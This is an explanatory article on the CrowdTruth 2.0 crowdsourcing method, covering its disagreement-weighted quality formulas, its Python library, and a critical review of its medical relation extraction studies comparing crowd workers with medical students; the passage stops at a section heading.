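# CrowdTruth 2.0 and the medical relation extraction studies

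## What CrowdTruth is for and how it developed

CrowdTruth is a method for labelling data with many paid online workers. It uses disagreement among the workers to estimate how clear each item is, how reliable each worker is and how well each answer option works. Most labelling projects treat such disagreement as error and try to remove it. Lora Aroyo of VU University Amsterdam and Chris Welty, then at IBM Research, proposed the idea in 2013. Version 2.0 of its quality scores appeared in 2018.

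Aroyo and Welty first applied the method to medical relation extraction, in which a worker reads a sentence with two marked medical terms and decides which relation it expresses between them. The worker chooses from a list that includes "treat", "cause" and "side effect", may tick several relations, and can also answer "none" or "other". The answer is clear for "penicillin treats infection", an example that workers saw beside the definition of "treat". Aroyo and Welty (2015) discuss a harder sentence in *Truth Is a Lie*. It states that DDT was used during World War II, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that carry typhus. The marked terms are "antibiotics" and "typhus". A reader might infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since their shortage would otherwise be no reason to control the insects. A more literal reader finds no clear relation between the two terms.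 Workers gave a mix of answers, including "treat" and "prevent".

Researchers collect such answers to train and test programs that do the same task on far more text. The answers they accept as correct form the ground truth, or gold standard. They usually check its quality by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people give the same item the same label, corrected for chance agreement. When workers disagree, many projects use majority vote, which accepts an answer if at least half of the workers chose it. Distant supervision uses no human labellers. It assumes that a sentence expresses a relation if it names two terms that a database lists as related, so it would give the DDT sentence the same "treat" label as a sentence from a prescribing guide.

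To score a set of labels, researchers compare it with test labels that they trust. Precision is the share of sentences labelled with a relation that actually express it. Recall is the share of sentences expressing the relation that are labelled with it. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only when both are high. All three measures need a yes-or-no answer for every test sentence, which fits poorly with CrowdTruth's premise that some sentences may not have one.

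### The case against a single right answer

Aroyo and Welty start from the premise that some sentences have more than one defensible reading. One of their example sentences links gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators labeled the relation "cause" and others "side effect". "Cause" means strict, sufficient causation, while "side effect" means a condition that may arise from a drug. Readers cannot tell from the sentence which label applies, and Aroyo and Welty found that experts could not reliably decide either.

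Their next premise is that ordinary labelling practice hides such cases. In many projects only one person labels each example, often for more than 90 percent of the data, so disagreement on those examples cannot appear. When disagreement does appear, project leaders write stricter guidelines. The 2002 guidelines for ACE, a standard dataset for relation extraction, told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital, even though the sentence was about her getting away from it. Voting hides disagreement at a later stage. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which ten workers describe a sound in keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", and one each "echo" and "loud". Majority vote keeps "animal" and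 discards the rest, including the more specific "dog barking".

If both premises hold, agreement alone is a poor measure of label quality. A project can raise its agreement score by imposing an arbitrary rule, and a low score may be due more to the sentences than to the annotators.

The examples make the first premise hard to deny, although they don't show how common such sentences are. The complaint about guidelines is less well supported. Aroyo and Welty cite cases of bad rules and their own experience, but no controlled comparison of short and long instructions. A case from their early trials also counts against the complaint. In *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, Aroyo and Welty (2013) report that workers at first missed many of the experts' "diagnose" labels because lay people understood the word differently. Better instructions, in the form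 of a short definition and an example, corrected the misunderstanding and brought the workers into line.

*Truth Is a Lie* also makes the much broader claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. The labelling method does not depend on this claim, because one can believe that gadolinium either does or does not cause the disease and still accept that a particular sentence does not settle the question.

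The narrower argument is still current. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues, filtering 30,897 records down to 3,042. They describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation practices treat human disagreement as technical noise.

### The early study of 90 sentences

The first evidence came from a small study that Aroyo and Welty described in an IBM research report in April 2013. They used distant supervision to find candidate sentences in Wikipedia's medical articles, and offered workers 12 relations plus "none" and "other". The final experiment covered 90 sentences in three batches of 30, with 15 workers per sentence. Two medical experts did the same task, and two other experts then judged which relations were reasonable readings of each sentence.

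The best-known figure from this work is that two experts agreed on the correct relation only 30% of the time. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) give this figure for a set of 90 sentences in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*. In the 2013 report, however, it comes from the initial trials, which used sets of 10 or 20 sentences and a longer list of options that overlapped heavily. The list included "treats", "treated by" and "may treat", so two experts could understand a sentence in the same way and still tick different boxes. Aroyo and Welty dropped the overlapping options before the final experiment, and they report no agreement rate between the experts for the final 90 sentences. The 30% figure shows that experts can disagree a great deal on this task, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would agree when using a well-designed list.

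On the final 90 sentences, the crowd's answers included every relation that the experts had chosen. A relation chosen by at least one worker was a reasonable reading 81% of the time. Average accuracy across the 12 relations was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, but the crowd's lead depends on "associated with", a loose relation that overlaps with most of the others, on which the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without it, the averages are about 0.80 for the crowd and 0.84 for the experts. The crowd was better at recovering the range of possible readings, but its top choice was acceptable for 74% of sentences, while the experts' top choice was always acceptable. Aroyo and Welty concede that the approach can look self-promoting, because a wider range of acceptable answers makes high precision and recall easier to reach.

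### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Workers may disagree because a sentence is unclear, a worker is careless, or an answer option is vague. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) presents these possibilities as a "triangle of disagreement", whose corners are the unit (the item to be labelled, here a sentence), the worker and the annotation (a possible answer). It adapts the triangle of reference, an older diagram from the theory of meaning that connects a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it.

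When two workers label a sentence differently, their answers alone don't show whether the cause is the sentence, one of the workers or the answer options. CrowdTruth therefore has many workers label each sentence and has each worker label several sentences, then looks for patterns in the disagreement. If workers who usually agree split over one sentence, the sentence is probably unclear. A careless worker tends to differ from the others on most sentences. A vague option such as "associated with" produces inconsistent answers wherever it might apply.

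These patterns interfere with one another, however. A careful worker who is given confusing sentences will disagree with other workers and look careless, so in the early version of the method, Aroyo and Welty left out the least clear sentences before scoring the workers. Aroyo and Welty (2014) found in *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth* that scores for detecting bad workers improved significantly when they took account of the quality of the sentences and the relations. Version 2.0 builds that dependence into all its main scores.

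Disagreement between workers does not reveal a mistake that most of them share, because their agreement makes the sentence seem clear. One sentence in the 2013 study named *Staphylococcus aureus* as a cause of pneumonia and *Streptococcus agalactiae* as a cause of pneumonia in newborn babies. The marked terms were "Streptococcus" and the first "pneumonia", which the sentence connects to the other bacterium, but twelve of the fifteen workers chose "cause". The expert judges counted this as wrong, though Aroyo and Welty thought the reading arguable. In principle, a careful worker could also seem careless if nobody else shared that worker's readings.

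### From the 2013 proposal to version 2.0

The work grew out of a machine-reading programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and out of IBM's effort to adapt its question-answering system Watson to medicine. Welty had been a technical leader of the team that built Watson for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The name came from a Web Science conference paper, *Crowd Truth*, which proposed a "crowd truth" that would preserve the diversity of interpretations. A second paper, *Measuring crowd truth for medical relation extraction* (2013), reported 0.98 accuracy in detecting low-quality workers and an F1 of 0.87 in recognising sentences useful for training.

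Version 1.0 was both a web platform and a set of scores. Inel, Khamkham and colleagues built the platform at VU University Amsterdam and IBM in the Netherlands and described it in *CrowdTruth* (2014), which Welty did not co-author. The platform prepared text, images and video for labelling, sent the tasks to the online labour marketplaces CrowdFlower and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers. The team developed it mainly for Watson's medical text, but also used it to label events in newspaper articles and videos, and flowers in pictures from the Rijksmuseum. Welty left IBM for Google Research in the summer of 2014 and continued to work on the method with the Amsterdam group.

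Version 1.1 extended the scores to open-ended tasks, in which workers supply their own words or highlight parts of a text. Such tasks have no fixed list of answers, so the team first groups similar answers to keep synonyms from counting as disagreement. The paper on version 1.1 appeared in September 2018, after the 2.0 metrics were published.

Dumitrache, Inel, Aroyo, Benjamin Timmermans (IBM Netherlands) and Welty presented version 2.0 at a workshop in Zurich on 5 July 2018. The new formulas calculate the quality of units, workers and annotations together, weighting each by the others, and repeat the calculation until the values settle. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 score a single answer with a cosine, which measures how closely the workers' combined answers point to that option. In the ten-worker sound example, "animal" scores 0.79. Version 2.0 instead uses the share of workers who chose the answer,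 weighted by worker quality, so "animal" would score 0.50 if all ten workers counted equally. A cut-off chosen for one score therefore cannot simply be reused for the other.

The main medical studies predate the 2.0 formulas. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty studied 902 sentences in *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth* (2015) and expanded the dataset to 3,984 in a later paper. Both papers used the cosine, under the name sentence-relation score, so their comparisons between crowd workers and medical experts are evidence about that earlier score, not version 2.0. The 2.0 paper lists first uses in judging topical relevance, identifying the sense in which a sentence uses a word, and extracting relations from sentences.

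### The software

The 2.0 scores are available in a free Python package, `crowdtruth`, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Piwheels' *CrowdTruth* page lists version 1.0 as released in May 2017, version 2.0 on 3 July 2018 and version 2.1 on 5 October 2018. It showed no newer release in May 2026.

Development had largely stopped well before then. RepositoryStats' *CrowdTruth / CrowdTruth-core* page shows a single change to the main branch of the public code between January 2022 and March 2025. The latest release of the original package remains 2.1. PyPI's *crowdtruth-fork* page offers version 2.1.1, but that is a separate copy of the code under another name.

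## Computing the CrowdTruth 2.0 scores

The 2.0 quality scores for units, workers and annotations depend on one another, so none can be calculated first. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore start every score at 1, the maximum, and recalculate all the scores in rounds until they stabilize. They then use the final worker scores to calculate how strongly each unit expresses each answer.

### Annotation vectors

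A worker's annotation vector for a unit has one entry per answer option, which is 1 if the worker chose that option and 0 if not. The medical task has 14 options, so a worker who ticks only "treat" produces a vector with one 1 and thirteen 0s. The unit vector is the sum of the vectors of everyone who labelled the unit, so each entry counts the votes for that option.

The medical task is closed, meaning every unit has the same list of options. In an open-ended task, a unit's list consists of the answers its workers gave, so it can differ between units.

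### The quality scores

All three quality scores rest on comparisons between answers, and two of them use a weighted cosine. For two vectors x and y on the same unit, with x(a) and y(a) as their entries for annotation a, the formula is:

wcos(x, y) = Σ AQS(a) x(a) y(a) / √( Σ AQS(a) x(a)² × Σ AQS(a) y(a)² )

The sums run over all the annotations, and AQS(a) is the quality score of annotation a. The result is 1 if two workers chose exactly the same options and 0 if they chose none of the same options. Suppose one worker ticks "treat" and another ticks both "treat" and "prevent". If the two options have equal quality scores, the result is 0.71. If the score of "prevent" is half that of "treat", the extra tick matters less and the result rises to 0.82.

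The unit quality score (UQS) is the average agreement between pairs of workers on unit u:

UQS(u) = Σ wcos(i, j, u) WQS(i) WQS(j) / Σ WQS(i) WQS(j)

Both sums run over all pairs of different workers i and j who labelled the unit, and wcos(i, j, u) compares their vectors. WQS(i) is the quality score of worker i, so a pair gets little weight if either worker has a low score.

The worker quality score is the product of two kinds of agreement:

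WQS(i) = WWA(i) × WUA(i)

Worker-worker agreement (WWA) compares worker i with the other workers one at a time:

WWA(i) = Σ wcos(i, j, u) WQS(j) UQS(u) / Σ WQS(j) UQS(u)

These sums cover every unit u that worker i labelled and every other worker j on that unit. Worker-unit agreement (WUA) compares worker i with the rest of the crowd taken together:

WUA(i) = Σ wcos(v(i, u), V(u) − v(i, u)) UQS(u) / Σ UQS(u)

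Here v(i, u) is the worker's own vector, V(u) is the unit vector, and the sums cover the units that worker i labelled. Subtracting v(i, u) from V(u) keeps workers' agreement with themselves from raising their scores. Both formulas give unclear units less weight, so careful workers who received them are penalized less.

Because WQS multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1, it tends to look low. A worker with 0.7 on both parts gets 0.49. The other formulas use the score as a weight, and it is not the share of answers that the worker got right.

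The annotation quality score (AQS) depends on how often one worker's choice of an annotation predicts another's. The 2.0 paper prints this formula with two wrong indices: an s where the unit u belongs, and an r where the annotation a belongs. The corrected version is:

P(a, i | j) = Σ UQS(u) v(i, u, a) v(j, u, a) / Σ UQS(u) v(j, u, a)

The sums cover the units that both workers labelled, and v(i, u, a) is worker i's entry for annotation a on unit u. The result is the probability that worker i chose a on a unit where worker j did, with clearer units counting for more. AQS averages these probabilities over ordered pairs of different workers:

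AQS(a) = Σ WQS(i) WQS(j) P(a, i | j) / Σ WQS(i) WQS(j)

If worker j never chose a on the shared units, the probability is zero divided by zero, and the published code leaves that pair out of both sums.

Computing AQS requires the same option to be available on many units. In an open-ended task, "dog barking" may be an answer to one sound and never appear again, so there is no way to measure how consistently workers use it. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore set AQS to 1 for every answer in such tasks, which turns the weighted cosine into an ordinary cosine.

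Once the three quality scores have settled, the unit-annotation score (UAS) gives the weighted share of workers who chose annotation a for unit u:

UAS(u, a) = Σ v(i, u, a) WQS(i) / Σ WQS(i)

The sums cover all workers on the unit. If all the workers have the same quality, UAS is the fraction who chose the annotation.

### A worked example

Suppose three workers label one sentence in a closed task. The first picks A and the other two pick B.

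In the first round, every weight is 1. Only one of the three pairs of workers agrees, so UQS is 1/3. The worker who picked A agrees with nobody and gets a WQS of 0. Each worker who picked B agrees with one of the other two, so their WWA is 1/2. The other two votes are one A and one B, so their WUA is 1/√2, or 0.707. Multiplying WWA by WUA gives a WQS of 0.354. AQS is 1/2 for B and 0 for A.

In the second round, the first worker has no weight, so only the pair of workers who agree counts. UQS rises to 1, and each of those two workers gets a WQS of 1. A third round changes nothing. UAS is now 1 for B and 0 for A, so the scores no longer reflect the disagreement.

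If a second sentence is added on which all three workers pick C, the first worker has some agreement with the other two, and the scores for the first sentence converge to different values.

| Score | First round, one sentence | Settled, one sentence | Settled, two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UQS of the first sentence | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| WQS of the worker who picked A | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| WQS of each worker who picked B | 0.354 | 1 | 8/9 |
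| AQS of B | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| UAS of B | 0.67 (raw share) | 1 | 0.8 |
| UAS of A | 0.33 (raw share) | 0 | 0.2 |

Adding one sentence moved the first sentence's UQS from 1 to 1/2, even though the votes on the first sentence did not change, because the added sentence gave the first worker's vote some weight. With nine sentences on which all three workers pick C, the first worker's WQS would be about 0.93, and UAS for A would be 0.32, almost the raw share. Each worker therefore needs to share many units with other workers. If a project gives people only one or two sentences each, its scores will be unreliable however many people it hires.

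The lone vote disappears by design. In the copy of the library's *test_metrics* hosted by Scrutinizer, a code-analysis service, one test gives a single unit to crowds of three to ten workers in which one worker disagrees with all the rest. The test passes only if the dissenter ends with a WQS of 0 and the unit and other workers all end with scores of 1. The developers apply it to both closed and open-ended tasks.

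### Conformity and the filter for low-quality workers

As the example suggests, a worker gains weight only by agreeing with other workers, and an answer loses weight when the workers who chose it lose weight. This is awkward for a method built on respect for disagreement. A reviewer of the paper on version 1.1 raised a related point in Semantic Web Journal's open peer review, and thought the metrics captured levels of agreement more than disagreement as such.

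A minority's judgments can also lose all their weight when its members agree with one another. Suppose two of five workers always read a set of sentences as "side effect" while the other three always read them as "cause". The first round gives the two a WQS of 0.08 each and the three 0.35 each. Later rounds push the two to 0 and the three to 1, so every sentence looks perfectly clear. Adding more sentences does not help if the same workers split the same way each time. The final scores are the same whether the two workers were careless or had a defensible reading that the others missed.

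Dumitrache et al. suggest that WWA can help to find "communities of thought", or groups of like-minded workers. But WWA averages a worker's agreement with all of their colleagues, so a small group that agrees internally still scores low. Finding such a group would require looking at the agreement between pairs of workers before averaging.

In the paper on version 1.1, Dumitrache and colleagues respond to the concern about conformity by saying that they aim to penalize workers who constantly disagree with everyone else, not people who merely depart from the majority. This defence is reasonable for a worker who dissents on a few sentences, and the nine-sentence case above supports it. It is weaker for the two workers who consistently read "side effect", since they too constantly disagree with most of the crowd.

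Version 1.1 removes low-quality workers before it scores the answers. For each worker, the filter checks WWA and an equivalent of WUA, and optionally the average number of annotations chosen per unit. It flags workers whose values fall outside the standard deviation for the task. The cut-off is not fixed, because normal levels of agreement vary between tasks and tend to be lower in open-ended ones. The team also checked a sample of the results by hand, which matters because a cut-off relative to the group will usually flag somebody, even in a careful crowd.

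Counting a worker's annotations can reveal that they tick every option, which agreement scores miss. If all options have equal quality, a worker who ticks all 14 has a cosine of 0.27 with anyone who ticks just one, while a careful worker who ticks a single, different option gets 0. Ticking everything can therefore produce more agreement than an honest minority answer. The 2.0 formulas reduce a poor worker's weight without removing anyone, but they do not include the number of annotations, so users who suspect this behaviour have to check for it themselves.

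Version 1.1 is also designed to discourage lazy answers in the task itself. "None" is often the quickest option, so workers who choose it must write an explanation.

### Running the library

The Python package needs a file with one row per worker per unit and a short configuration class. This one would process answers to the worked example:

```python
import crowdtruth
from crowdtruth.configuration import DefaultConfig

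class ExampleTask(DefaultConfig):
    inputColumns = ["sentence"]
    outputColumns = ["answer"]
    open_ended_task = False
    annotation_vector = ["a", "b", "c"]
    annotation_separator = " "

    def processJudgments(self, judgments):
        judgments["answer"] = judgments["answer"].str.lower()
        return judgments

data, config = crowdtruth.load(file="answers.csv", config=ExampleTask())
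results = crowdtruth.run(data, config)
```

The first two fields name the columns that hold the material shown to workers and the answers they gave. `annotation_vector` lists the options in a closed task, and `annotation_separator` is the character between answers when a worker chose several. `processJudgments` cleans up the raw answers so they match the listed options. The package can read the column names used by CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight. For other files, `customPlatformColumns` names the columns that hold the answer, unit and worker identifiers and the start and submission times.

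Two defaults are worth checking before the first run. The configuration code on Scrutinizer sets `open_ended_task` to True, so anyone with a fixed list of options needs to change it for the library to calculate AQS. The code also removes empty rows, which could matter if a blank answer means the worker found nothing to mark.

The results come in three tables. `results["units"]` holds UQS and UAS for each unit, `results["workers"]` holds WQS and its two parts, and `results["annotations"]` holds AQS. The library labels worker-unit agreement `wsa`. Columns ending in `_initial` hold first-round values, except the initial UAS column, which holds the raw share of votes. Comparing the initial and final columns is the easiest way to see how much the repeated weighting has changed the scores.

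CrowdTruth's official tutorial computes the scores for real medical sentences, each labelled by 15 workers in 2014. On a sentence about treating diarrhoea with octreotide, 12 of the 15 chose "treats". Weighting raised the UAS for that answer from 0.80 to 0.87 and the sentence's UQS from 0.60 to 0.71. On a less clear sentence about blood pressure, one worker chose "part of", and the UAS for that answer fell from 0.067 to 0.00004 because the weighting left that worker with almost no influence. On a sentence about goitre, however, the UAS for "none", which also had a single vote, rose from 0.067 to 0.094. The UQS for the blood pressure sentence rose only from 0.12 to 0.13, so the sentence still scored as ambiguous after weighting. A large rise in UQS together with a sharp fall in a minority answer's UAS would be a good reason to reread the sentence.

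One worker in the tutorial's table labelled only one sentence and has a WQS of 0.12. Since there is no other sentence to compare, that score could be due to the worker or the sentence.

AQS also needs careful interpretation, because a low score can mean that an option is rare in the data rather than poorly defined. If few sentences in a sample express a relation, most votes for it will be stray ones that nobody else shares. In the tutorial, AQS ranges from 0.83 for "treats" to 0.02 for "side effect". "Location" gets only 0.10, although its meaning is fairly plain, while the vague "associated with" gets 0.26.

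### Differences between the code and the paper

The latest snapshot of *crowdtruth.models.metrics* on Scrutinizer follows the main formulas, including the corrected version of AQS. It calculates every score in a round from the previous round's values, so the order of calculation within a round does not affect the result.

The 2.0 paper and the code use different stopping rules. The paper's rule is to add up the changes in all the scores and stop when the total falls below a threshold, for which it gives no value. The code stops when every score has changed by less than 0.001. A sum grows with the number of units and workers, so the code's rule is easier to apply to datasets of different sizes.

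The other difference between the paper and the code affects the scores. In the paper, WUA compares a worker's votes with an unweighted count of the other workers' votes. After the first round, the code multiplies each worker's votes by that worker's quality before adding them up. If the one-sentence example is treated as an open-ended task with AQS fixed at 1, the printed formula would count the lone vote for A in full when scoring the other two workers, and their WQS would settle at 0.707. In the code, that vote has no weight and their WQS reaches 1, as the outlier test requires. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper alone would get different worker scores.

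Old results from open-ended tasks also call for caution because of a mistake in an earlier snapshot of the code on Scrutinizer. For the worker under comparison, the code always used the starting quality score of 1 instead of the score from the correct round. It then subtracted a full vote from a total of reduced votes, which could make agreement negative. In the three-worker example, the two workers who agreed would have had a WUA of −1 in the second round. A later snapshot on Scrutinizer corrects the mistake and logs a warning if agreement falls below zero, and the latest code keeps the correction. The mistake did not affect closed tasks.

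### Why old thresholds do not carry over

The medical studies used a threshold to turn the older sentence-relation score into yes-or-no labels. Dumitrache and colleagues compute that score, in effect, by dividing the votes for a relation by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts, without weighting workers by quality.

One example sentence is "If TB is a concern, a PPD is performed", in which PPD is a skin test for tuberculosis. "Diagnose" received 7 votes, "treat" and "associated with" 3 each, and "prevent" and "other" 1 each. The cosine for "diagnose" is 7/√69, or 0.84. If 15 workers of equal quality made one choice each, UAS would be 7/15, or 0.47. At a threshold of 0.5, the sentence is labeled as expressing "diagnose" under the older cosine score but not under UAS.

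The cosine can't be simply converted to UAS, because it is higher when the other votes are more scattered. If the remaining 8 votes had all gone to one rival relation, the cosine for "diagnose" would fall to 0.66. If they had gone to eight different relations, it would rise to 0.93. UAS would be 0.47 in both cases, because it measures only the weighted support for the answer itself.

The new UAS values are easy to confuse with the older scores because the tutorial also calls them "sentence-relation scores". Anyone moving to version 2.0 has to choose a new threshold, which requires some labels they already trust. The Semantic Web Journal reviewer raised the same problem with version 1.1, because finding the best threshold requires comparison with a ground truth, which a new project may not have.

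## Labelling medical sentences with a crowd and testing the labels against experts

The claim that a crowd can label medical text as well as experts rests mainly on two studies that used the older sentence-relation score. Dumitrache and colleagues tested only the "cause" relation in 2015. In 2018 they added "treat" and expanded the data from 902 to 3,984 sentences.

### The sentences and the people who labelled them

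The sentences come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Chang Wang and James Fan had collected them by distant supervision to train a relation extraction program. They took related terms from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. The UMLS relation was "cause" for 1,828 of the 3,984 sentences and "treat" for 1,043, and the rest came from ten other relations.

Workers on CrowdFlower did three tasks. In the first, ten workers could add up to three words on each side of a medical term that looked incomplete, because automatic matching might mark only "fever" in "viral hemorrhagic fever". Fifteen workers then chose relations from the 14 options, and ten more gave the direction, such as which term is the cause and which is the effect. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty added the first and third tasks to correct the crowd's most common errors (*CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity*,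 2015).

The experts were third-year medical students at American universities who had just taken the national licensing exam. They labelled a random sample of 975 sentences, one student per sentence, and judged only whether the relation suggested by UMLS was present. If UMLS suggested "symptom", the student did not consider "cause". To get enough negative examples of "cause", the researchers reused sentences that were positive for other relations. A sentence that expresses both "symptom" and "cause" could therefore be wrongly labelled negative for "cause", even though no student had judged it for that relation.

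The 2018 paper lists costs of $0.66 per sentence for the crowd and $2.00 for the experts, a ratio of about a third, but says the crowd cost two thirds as much as the experts. The pay rates in the 2015 paper suggest that two thirds is about right. Workers earned 4, 5 and 1 cents per answer in the three tasks, so a full set of answers cost $1.25 per sentence before any platform fees, and the relation task alone cost $0.75. The $0.66 may be the ratio, misprinted as a dollar amount. Dumitrache and colleagues say that the students' limited time was a bigger obstacle than their pay.

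CrowdTruth has published the sentences, the raw answers, the task templates and the test labels. An archived copy is on Zenodo as *Medical Relation Extraction Gold Standard with CrowdTruth*. The dataset's description lists 955 expert-labelled sentences and 1,787 "cause" sentences, while the 2018 paper lists 975 and 1,828.

### From votes to a training score

One sentence describes renal osteodystrophy, a bone disease, as a general complication of chronic renal failure. "Cause" received 10 votes, "symptom" 2, and "diagnose", "location" and "associated with" 1 each. The sentence-relation score for "cause" is 10/√107, or 0.97, and the score for "symptom" is 0.19.

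The program trained on these labels needs a positive or negative answer for each relation, but it can give some examples more weight than others. At a threshold of 0.5, "cause" counts as positive and keeps its score of 0.97. "Symptom" falls below the threshold, so the researchers subtract 1 from its score and get −0.81. The program uses the sign as the answer and the absolute value as the weight. A relation that nobody chose gets −1, so it influences the training more than one just below the threshold, which gets about −0.5.

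In the 2015 study, Dumitrache and colleagues rescaled the scores to much narrower ranges, from 0.85 to 1 for positives and from −1 to −0.85 for negatives. Crowd scores rarely reach 1, while an expert's "yes" always counts as 1, and they found that this difference weakened the crowd's positive examples too much in a small dataset. The 2018 paper describes the wider ranges and a larger expert sample, but its precision, recall and F1 for the crowd-trained and expert-trained "cause" models match the 2015 results to three decimals. The figures were probably carried over, so the 2018 "cause" result should not count as a replication.

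### How the researchers made the test labels

The researchers needed a third set of labels to judge both the crowd and the experts. They first found the threshold at which the crowd agreed most often with the experts, which was 0.7 for "cause" and 0.6 for "treat". They then accepted every label on which the crowd and the experts agreed, which settled 755 of the 902 sentences in the 2015 study. They decided the remaining cases themselves, and in 2018 they dropped 32 "cause" and 15 "treat" sentences that they could not decide.

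One of the dropped sentences is a question about whether acetaminophen will prevent the pain of an immunization. Its crowd score for "treat" was 0.995, but its expert label was negative. The 2018 paper states that all 15 dropped "treat" sentences had positive expert labels, yet both of the examples it prints have negative labels.

This procedure limits what the label-quality scores can show. When the crowd and the expert agreed, both count as correct, even if they made the same mistake. When they disagreed, one had to be right and the other wrong, so the comparison depends entirely on how often the researchers sided with the crowd. The researchers do not report hiding which label came from which source.

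The 2018 paper presents as a finding that the crowd's labels are best at the threshold where they agree most with the experts' labels. The procedure also helps to explain this result, because moving the threshold changes some crowd labels that the researchers had already accepted as correct, and each of those changes counts as an error.

### Label quality and trained classifiers

Dumitrache and colleagues compared four sets of labels: the crowd's, the experts', those from distant supervision, and those of one randomly chosen worker per sentence. They then trained Wang and Fan's program on each set using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the sentences into five parts and tests the program on each part after training it on the other four.

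| Relation | Source of labels | Label F1 | Classifier precision | Classifier recall | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Crowd | 0.907 | 0.565 | 0.743 | 0.642 |
| Cause | Experts | 0.844 | 0.672 | 0.604 | 0.638 |
| Cause | Distant supervision | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.844 | 0.575 |
| Cause | Single worker | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.473 | 0.483 |
| Treat | Crowd | 0.966 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.854 |
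| Treat | Experts | 0.912 | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| Treat | Distant supervision | – | 0.767 | 0.968 | 0.856 |
| Treat | Single worker | – | 0.774 | 0.856 | 0.811 |

Dumitrache and colleagues calculate the crowd's label F1 with thresholds of 0.7 for "cause" and 0.6 for "treat", but use 0.5 for both when training the classifier on crowd labels. They suggest that the lower threshold produces a better model because it supplies more positive examples.

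The crowd was clearly ahead on label F1, but most of that lead disappeared after training. For "treat", the model trained by distant supervision had the highest F1, though the differences among the crowd, expert and distant-supervision models were not significant. The model learns from the types of the two terms, and most sentences that mark a drug and a disease express "treat", so guessing "treat" whenever those types appear works well.

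### Different kinds of error

Experts tended to read facts they already knew into sentences. One example is a sentence about the first person to describe the relation between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The expert label was "cause", which is medically true but not stated in the sentence. Distant supervision makes this mistake more likely because it selects pairs of terms that are known to be related.

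Workers more often chose a relation that was in the sentence but did not link the marked terms. In one sentence recommending influenza treatments such as "antivirals" and "antibiotics", those two terms were marked. Some workers chose "treat", although that relation holds between the drugs and influenza.

A large majority of workers sometimes makes the same mistake, although Dumitrache and colleagues argue that all 15 are unlikely to do so. In one of their examples, a sentence stating that inhibiting insulin secretion helps to prevent diabetes scored 0.949 for the "treat" relation between insulin and diabetes, a label the researchers judged wrong.

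The researchers' judgments were not always consistent either. Another sentence lists pellagra as a disease caused by a lack of niacin. The researchers sided with the expert, who chose "treat", although no worker did. Niacin does treat pellagra, but a reader has to infer that from the deficiency, much as the expert supplied the cause in the haemophilia sentence.

### Testing the claim of expert-level quality

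The crowd had an advantage because the researchers chose its thresholds using the same test labels used to score it, while the experts' yes-or-no answers had no threshold to adjust. At the 0.5 threshold used for training, Dumitrache and colleagues report a label F1 of 0.838 for the crowd on "cause", slightly below the experts' 0.844. At 0.7, where the crowd's labels were best, the crowd-trained classifier had an F1 of 0.613, below the expert-trained model's 0.638. In these results, the crowd does not beat the experts on both measures for "cause" at any single threshold.

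Dumitrache and colleagues compared the "cause" classifiers using McNemar's test, which checks whether the sentences that only one of two models classifies correctly are split between the models more unevenly than chance would explain. The result is easy to misread because the test compares numbers of errors, not F1 scores. In an *Appendix* on significance tests, Dror and Reichart (2018) recommend McNemar's test for tables of right and wrong answers. For F1, they recommend bootstrap or permutation tests, which rely on repeated resampling or reshuffling.

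The difference matters here because the crowd-trained model has the higher F1 but makes more errors. It makes about 0.83 errors (missed relations plus false alarms) per sentence that expresses "cause", while the expert-trained model makes about 0.69. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from precision and recall averaged over the five test parts. Dumitrache and colleagues' accuracy figures also favour the expert-trained model, at 0.818 against 0.784 for the crowd-trained one. The reported p = 0.016 is therefore evidence that the expert-trained model made fewer errors, although the papers present it as support for the crowd.

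For "treat", the same calculation gives 0.30 errors for the crowd-trained model and 0.33 for the expert-trained one, a difference that was not significant.

The tests of label quality also have problems. For "cause", the 2015 and 2018 papers both report F1 scores of 0.907 for the crowd and 0.844 for the experts, but the 2015 paper gives p = 0.007 and the 2018 paper gives p > 0.5. The 2018 chi-square value, 0.034, would mean that the crowd and the experts made almost the same number of errors. But if both F1 scores cover the same sentences, the crowd made at most about three quarters as many errors as the experts. The 2018 test may have used the 0.5 threshold, at which the two F1 scores are nearly equal. For "treat", the 2018 paper gives p = 0.002 with a chi-square of 5.127, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, still below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

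The expert side of the comparison was also weak, because each sentence had only one student's judgment but answers from at least ten workers. On "treat", the expert labels scored slightly below those of a single randomly chosen worker. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that the students made mistakes and that several experts per sentence would have been better, though they expect that experts would still disagree. They also point out that dropping the undecidable sentences put CrowdTruth at a disadvantage, since they designed it for such cases. Their point about the dropped sentences is fair, but it does not resolve the problem of the thresholds.

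The results support the narrower claim that many lay workers together can produce training data about as useful as one medical student's judgments. Even this is notable, because researchers still doubt crowds in specialist fields. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves crowd workers out of its comparison partly because they might not label specialist data well enough.

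### The larger comparison with distant supervision

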